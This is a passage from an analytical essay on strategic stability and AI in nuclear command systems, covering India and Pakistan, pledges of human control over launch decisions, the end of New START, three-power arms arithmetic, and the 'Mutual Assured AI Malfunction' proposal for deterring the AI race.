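South Asia fits the narrow definition badly for a different reason. Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and it relies on the threat of using them to offset India's larger conventional forces. Under the narrow definition, this is a constant source of crisis instability, with or without AI. Pakistani strategists tend to see the threat as stabilizing because they believe it keeps India from invading.

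Pakistan has reason to fear AI that makes Indian conventional strikes faster and more precise, because India might believe it could punish Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response. An Indian planner could welcome the same technology because it would give India an option between doing nothing and risking a nuclear war.

India also has to think about China. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts at an Indian think tank, cites the deadly border clash with China in 2020 and the fighting with Pakistan in 2025. It calls for India to make its nuclear command systems more resilient and says the country must keep pace with both neighbours. But Pakistan can't assume that weapons and sensors India buys with China in mind won't be used against Pakistan. It has been developing missiles with several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that Pakistani analysts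 describe as AI-enabled. On the narrow definition, this is arms race instability even if India's motives are entirely defensive.

Warning times are short because the two countries share a border. India keeps some Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which allows it to store them with their warheads attached, and some analysts read this as preparation for launching on warning. India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy a long-range warning radar. Yet ORF sees little sign that India will automate nuclear command in the short to medium term, since its military AI is at an early stage and politicians keep tight control of its nuclear weapons. Only the political council of India's Nuclear Command Authority can authorise their use.

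The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best recent test of these ideas, but some claims about it are better supported than others. India struck the Nur Khan air base, which is near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. This doesn't show that India was aiming at those centres, because Nur Khan is an important base for transport and refuelling aircraft and would have been an attractive target anyway. The claim that India also struck a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills has weaker support. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak, although a strike on a hillside need not cause one.

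Pakistan's claim that it had 30 to 45 seconds to identify an incoming BrahMos missile is physically plausible. The missile flies at almost three times the speed of sound, or roughly a kilometre a second, so the figure would fit a radar that first detected it 30 to 45 kilometres away, which is believable for a missile flying low. But Pakistan had an interest in stressing the nuclear danger.

The evidence about AI is thinner. SIPRI's account of the missile's AI-based guidance relies on an article from the Center for International Strategic Studies, a Pakistani think tank. AI may matter more after the conflict than it did during it. SIPRI thinks the episode gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to speed up its own response. If Pakistan does so, this conflict will have made the next one more dangerous, even though it ended without nuclear use.

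### Human control of launch decisions

States with such different ideas of stability have still found something they can nearly agree on, which is that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have endorsed some version of this. The main texts cover different things:

| Text | Support | What stays under human control | Status |
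|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, July 2022 | France, UK, US | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Voluntary policy, restated in October 2025 |
| Blueprint for Action from a summit on military AI, September 2024 | Includes France, Pakistan, UK, US | Nuclear decision-making | Non-binding |
| Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | China, US | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement by two leaders |
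| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none nuclear-armed | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | Non-binding |

The US–Chinese wording is the narrowest. It would allow AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person then made the decision. The 2022 wording also covers actions that inform the decision, which presumably include early warning. But it doesn't specify how much a person has to do, so an officer who looks at an AI system's warning for ten seconds and passes it on might satisfy it.

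Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that replacing a human in the decision is "currently impractical". That is reassuring for now, but the objection could disappear as the technology improves. India told the UN in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential in military AI generally, but made no specific nuclear pledge.

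In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the UN's disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other opponents.

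France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution even though they support its principle. They jointly said in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) that it did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI, and they repeated their own pledge in the same paragraph. The objection has some merit, because the resolution mentions possible benefits for verifying disarmament but none for early warning. But it wouldn't have banned AI from warning systems, so the demand to publish and implement a policy may have bothered them more.

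The other objections were more varied. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that Russia considered a UN debate premature until the nuclear-armed states had discussed the issue themselves. Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow because it left out AI risks beyond nuclear command. That makes sense for a country that worries more about India's cruise missiles than about the computers in India's nuclear command system. Pakistan also complained that the resolution ignored differences in how states run their command systems and what they disclose.

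The nuclear-armed states have made little progress on the subject in 2026. The General Assembly put it on its agenda for the year, and in October the UN announced a broader initiative on military AI, as ABC News reported in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). On 4 December the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend, as Periódico Zócalo reported in *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

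The version of Perimetr that Soviet planners rejected, with no officers in the bunker, would break all of these pledges. The version they built might be acceptable under the US–Chinese wording, because officers still had to fire the command rockets. But those officers would have had little information beyond what the system gave them, and no leader to consult. Poseidon is also hard to classify. If a person orders the launch, the decision is human, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile either. But unlike a ballistic missile, Poseidon would travel autonomously for days, which none of the pledges clearly addresses.

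SIPRI thought states were unlikely to let inspectors read their software, and verification would be difficult even if they did. A state could install a different version after the inspectors left. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the code whether officers would question a recommendation in a real crisis or simply approve it. A state could also hide such a system, as the Soviet Union did with Perimetr for years.

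SIPRI quotes experts who say that commitments without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety", which seems too harsh. No autonomous nuclear weapon is known to be in service, so governments can make the promise now without giving anything up. Such a promise would be much harder to get once one of them had such a weapon and regarded it as essential. A public promise also gives officials and officers something to cite if a future leader wants to automate a launch to make a threat more credible. RSIS values the UN resolution mainly as a reference point and a forum for working out what control and oversight mean. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. One such safeguard could require a human team to confirm any warning using data the AI has not filtered.

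Even a well-designed rule of this kind would mostly address mistaken launches. It would not ease China's fear of attacks on its submarines or Pakistan's fear of a conventional strike on its command centres, because a human could order either attack.

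## Does the frame fail when there are more than two nuclear powers?

Human control of launch decisions would do little to slow an arms race, and arms races are harder to stop when they involve more than two states. *Conclusion* (Chyba and Legvold, 2020), the closing essay of a journal issue on strategic stability, describes how Russia and China see US missile defences against North Korea as a step towards stopping Russian and Chinese missiles. Even if no state involved is planning a first strike, China's response may then change what India builds, which will worry Pakistan.

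Outsiders can also destabilize a relationship between two states. The Russian analyst Dmitri Trenin warned in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mapping Global Strategic Stability in the Twenty-First Century* (2018) that a terrorist group might stage an attack to start a war between major powers. Smaller nuclear-armed states act on their own, so no understanding between Washington and Moscow can bind them.

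Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, expects AI to add to these dangers. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he compares tracking mobile targets to the way American car insurers use a phone app to record speed, acceleration and location until they can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison makes military tracking look a bit too easy, since drivers install the app willingly to get a discount, while missile crews will try to hide. But he also stresses that advanced technology is spreading to many more countries. A state's launchers could become easier to find because a country it has no quarrel with sells the data.

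Most of the senior experts Legvold drew on for *Contemplating Strategic Stability in a New Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019) doubted that one definition could usefully cover every nuclear relationship. They preferred to look for the most likely route to inadvertent nuclear war between each pair of rivals. Pakistan might use battlefield nuclear weapons against an Indian invasion, and India has promised massive retaliation. In a war over Taiwan, American or Chinese conventional strikes might hit nuclear weapons or warning systems by mistake. The United States imagines a Russian land grab backed by nuclear threats, while Russia imagines a long-range American air campaign against targets deep inside its territory.

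Yet most of the group still thought a secure second strike was central to the US–Russian relationship, and potentially to the US–Chinese one. Their criticism is much milder than saying the frame has failed. Trenin (2019), in *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, goes further and calls the old definition "no longer sufficient". He would also require that nuclear-armed states have no incentive to fight each other, even with conventional weapons.

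### The end of New START

The best evidence for the multipolar critique is the end of New START, the US–Russian treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. In a November 2026 paper, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, named two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal was too small given China's build-up. China therefore helped to end a treaty it had never signed, though the war might have been enough on its own.

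Something similar happened to the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it accused Russia of cheating. But Steven Miller, whose essay Chyba and Legvold summarise, thinks China was an underlying reason, because the treaty kept Washington and Moscow from matching China's growing missile force.

The end of New START hasn't yet set off a rapid build-up. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, wrote the same month that neither the United States nor Russia was rushing past the old limits (*Nuclear Deterrence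 Is Changing—So Must Diplomacy*, Freedom Frequency). She suggests that China, Britain and France jointly pledge not to undermine them.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), a report in the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Three leaders can agree on that need much more easily than on how many warheads each may have.

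In the interview *A View from the United States on Strategic Stability and Arms Control* (Pashina, 2026), Robert Legvold says that Cold War arms control no longer suits the situation. He expects several states to use informal measures to make military activity more predictable. Perry World House also doubts that the old model can work for three peers, and sees AI as a promising subject for smaller agreements. Its researchers argue that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. This is probably true of nuclear command systems, but less so of software that searches commercial satellite images.

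### The arithmetic of three powers

Whether three nuclear powers can reach a stable balance depends heavily on what each of them wants. Suppose each insists on matching the other two combined. If their arsenals are a, b and c, this requires:

a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b

Suppose three states have a, b and c warheads, and each wants to match the other two combined. Then a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b. Adding the first two conditions gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, so c can't be more than zero. Adding the other pairs shows that a and b must be zero too. Two states can match each other by having equal arsenals. But if three states start with 1,000 warheads each and keep trying to match the other two, they will build up to 2,000 each, then 4,000, then 8,000.

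Even less ambitious goals can conflict. Suppose the United States wants to match Russia and China combined, Russia wants only to equal the United States, and China stays at about 620 warheads, Gottemoeller's estimate of its current total. If the United States and Russia start with 1,550 each, the United States builds up to 2,170 and Russia follows. The United States then needs 2,790, and each further round adds 620. These figures are only illustrative, partly because they mix deployed warheads with China's whole stockpile. But Bolt's *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025) reports much the same conclusion from the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, who thinks parity with two rivals combined is probably impossible.

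Defenders of strategic stability can reply that no state needs parity. Trenin, despite his criticisms, also thinks the ability to retaliate now matters more than rough equality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the three states wants 400 warheads to survive a first strike, 200 for each rival, so that it could retaliate against one and still deter the other. It needs 1,000 warheads in total if 40 per cent would survive, and 2,000 if only 20 per cent would. All three states can meet such a goal at once, so the build-up can stop.

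AI tracking could lower the survival rate, and halving that rate doubles the number of warheads needed. It also doubles the number added by each additional rival, so a third rival would add 1,000 warheads to the requirement at 20 per cent survival, compared with 500 at 40 per cent.

The defenders' reply works best for weapons that survive by hiding. Suppose three states each keep the same number of single-warhead missiles in silos, and a warhead again has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target silo. One rival could aim one warhead at each of a state's silos, which would leave 20 per cent of its missiles. Two rivals acting together could aim two at each, which would leave 4 per cent. Each state would need 10,000 missiles for 400 to survive such a joint attack. The case is extreme, since both attackers would have to fire all their missiles and trust each other, but it helps explain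 why Bolt counts closer nuclear ties between Russia and China among the new dangers.

Krepinevich also worries that no state will want to fire second or third, which could tempt all three to fire first. Hiding forces is again the best way to reduce that temptation.

### The case for a narrow definition

Even Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's book that it had become difficult to know how many meanings "strategic stability" had. In the same book, James Acton responds with a narrow definition based on fear of a nuclear attack. It covers whatever that fear might lead either of two rivals to do, including firing weapons, raising the alert level and building more missiles.

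His main argument is that different dangers need different remedies. A state that fears a nuclear first strike needs forces that can survive, better warning and a reliable hotline. A state that might use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war needs a better conventional balance, or an opponent that gives up on regime change. Analysts who call both problems "instability" may recommend the wrong remedy.

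Deterring a small nuclear state can also conflict with keeping a crisis stable. Some American strategists want to be able to destroy such a state's entire arsenal, so that its leader can't use it to escape defeat. They accept that this ability might make the leader quicker to fire. AI that finds mobile launchers would make this choice more pressing. Under Acton's definition, people can agree that such AI makes a crisis less stable and still disagree about whether the added deterrence is worth the risk.

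Acton's definition doesn't require two superpowers. In October 1969, for example, China's defence minister put the country's nuclear forces on alert during a border crisis with the Soviet Union because he feared a Soviet nuclear attack. The definition also doesn't require both sides to believe in strategic stability. The United States put missiles on submarines without needing Soviet generals to share its theory, and this made it less likely to strike first out of fear.

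The definition's weakness is that it applies to only one pair of states at a time. In the example above, a state with 600 warheads and a 40 per cent survival rate would have 240 left after an attack. That is enough to deter either rival alone but not both at once, so each relationship looks stable when assessed separately. Analysts could account for this within Acton's definition by counting the warheads a state must hold back for its other rivals.

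Elbridge Colby, who co-edited the book, raised a different objection at a Carnegie Endowment (2013) discussion, arguing that a narrow focus on preventing nuclear use can weaken deterrence of a major conventional war. Perry World House quotes Colby, now the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, as saying in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear use. If AI targeting made small nuclear strikes look more practical without threatening anyone's ability to retaliate, this might not count as instability under Acton's definition.

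### The disarmament critique

Pavel Podvig (2012) has a more basic complaint: he calls the pursuit of strategic stability "the single most serious obstacle on the way toward nuclear disarmament", largely because nobody can say how much retaliation is enough. In the early 1980s, US intelligence estimated that the land, sea or air forces that survived a surprise attack could each destroy about 70 per cent of the Soviet economy's value, and Washington still worried that this might not deter Moscow. According to a Soviet document from the late 1980s, retaliation would destroy about 80 American targets, which seemed to be considered enough.

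This is a serious problem for the defenders' arithmetic. A state with two rivals and a 40 per cent survival rate needs 1,000 warheads if it must have 200 left for each rival, but only 400 if it must have 80. Podvig thinks even three warheads would be catastrophic for the country they hit, and by that standard the state would need only 15. The three-power problem does have a solution, but a government can choose the number of surviving warheads that justifies the arsenal it already wants.

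Podvig also argues that politics decides which threats count. In the late 1970s, Americans debated how to protect the new MX missile from a Soviet attack, and one plan would have shuttled the missiles around the country. The government eventually put them in silos that were as vulnerable as before. AI could easily become a similar excuse for a build-up, because nobody can prove that a future system won't find submarines.

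Still, governments don't always invent these fears. Acton cites historians who found that Nikita Khrushchev learned in early 1962 that the United States had studied a first strike. This was apparently one reason he sent missiles to Cuba.

Supporters of the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states backed in 2017, have a more direct objection, based on what the weapons do to people. Chyba and Legvold cite an estimate that one 750-kiloton warhead over Manhattan would kill more than 1.8 million people almost immediately. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme run by a women's peace organisation, want to eliminate the weapons. When the treaty's members called for human control at their conference in December 2026, this could only be a stopgap by their own standards, because the warhead would kill just as many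 people if a human ordered the strike.

Arms controllers generally accept that nuclear weapons will be around for some time. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls for a formal commitment to human control and for automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. States could do all this without giving up any warheads, and moving away from prompt retaliation would be easiest for those whose forces could survive a first strike.

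The Rome Declaration of July 2026 doesn't clearly belong to either camp. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and urged governments to halt both the nuclear and the AI arms races. Kimball cites the declaration to support a more modest demand, that governments avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations.

The three powers can meet the parity conditions only if none of them has nuclear weapons, but deterrence theorists doubt that a world without nuclear weapons would be stable, because countries would still know how to build them. Chyba and Legvold warn that states might race to rebuild their arsenals in a crisis, and that the first to succeed might feel pressure to use its weapons before its rivals caught up. They also think nuclear weapons have probably helped prevent another war between major powers like the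 Second World War, which killed over 60 million people.

But relying on deterrence is also risky. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points out that even a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of nuclear war comes to about 10 per cent over a century. Settling the argument would require knowing the chance of nuclear war with deterrence and the chance of a huge conventional war without it, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

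### Other ways to judge military AI

People who reject strategic stability as a frame still need a way to decide which uses of AI are most dangerous. The main alternatives have different strengths.

| Frame | Main question | AI it is most useful for judging | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic stability (narrow sense) | Does any state gain by striking first or building more? | Tracking of launchers and submarines | Mistakes and pressures that don't depend on the nuclear balance |
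| Escalation risk | How could a conflict turn nuclear? | Targeting and advice software in conventional war | Peacetime build-ups |
| Risk reduction | What would make nuclear use less likely? | Warning and command systems | Measures that reduce one risk but increase another |
| Humanitarian harm | What would nuclear use do to people? | Any AI that could make nuclear use more likely | Choosing between two imperfect safeguards |

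Bunn, who uses the risk-reduction frame, lists six reasons a leader might use nuclear weapons first. The leader might expect an attack, want to stop a rival from gaining dangerous capabilities, fear for the state's survival, hope to win an offensive war, try to coerce an opponent, or worry about losing the weapons. Acton's definition clearly covers only the expectation of an attack and, if the threat to the weapons is nuclear, the worry about losing them. Risk reduction covers all six, but Legvold notes that such a broad goal leaves open what states should do.

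The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its nuclear systems for dangers that AI might introduce. A good review might show that officers trust a warning system too much, but China couldn't use it to work out how many launchers to build if American tracking improves.

### Deterrence in the race for advanced AI

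In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former CEO of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then CEO of the data company Scale AI) applied deterrence to the race for AI itself. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI.

Under this proposal, a state would start by spying on its rivals' AI projects. If it saw a dangerous bid for dominance, it could secretly disrupt the AI's training, then openly attack the project's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb its data centres. To limit escalation, states would explain these steps in advance, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspections.

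MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but it depends on data centres that an opponent can destroy, whereas nuclear stability depends on weapons that can survive an attack. Protecting a data centre would therefore weaken MAIM, and might provoke an attack before the protections are in place.

Analysts at RAND were among those who questioned the comparison in 2025. A major objection is that MAIM encourages early attacks, because sabotage is useless once a rival has achieved dominance. Poor intelligence makes this worse. If a state's estimate of when a rival will succeed could be wrong by six months either way, it must attack when it thinks six months remain to be sure of acting in time, even though the rival might really be a year away. Critics also doubt that states could agree on what would justify an attack, or could detect an important software advance that requires no new buildings.

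Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that nuclear red lines are vague too, and that states could make AI red lines clearer over time. They also argued that rivals can learn a lot through spying, since data centres are large and AI companies' security is weak. The last point is convincing for now, but better security would make MAIM less reliable.

One possible red line is the full automation of AI research. Kimball reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that AI companies could be close to achieving it. But AI may take over the work task by task, with no obvious moment for a rival to act. A state that waits for full automation may be too late, but attacking at the first sign could start a war over ordinary software development.

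Having more than two powers makes MAIM harder to control, because any of them could attack by mistake. If four states each had a 5 per cent chance per year of sabotaging a project because of bad intelligence, the chance that at least one would do so in any given year would be about 19 per cent. The target might also blame the wrong country. And if the data centre also supported military communications, its owner might mistake the sabotage for the start of an attack on its nuclear command system.
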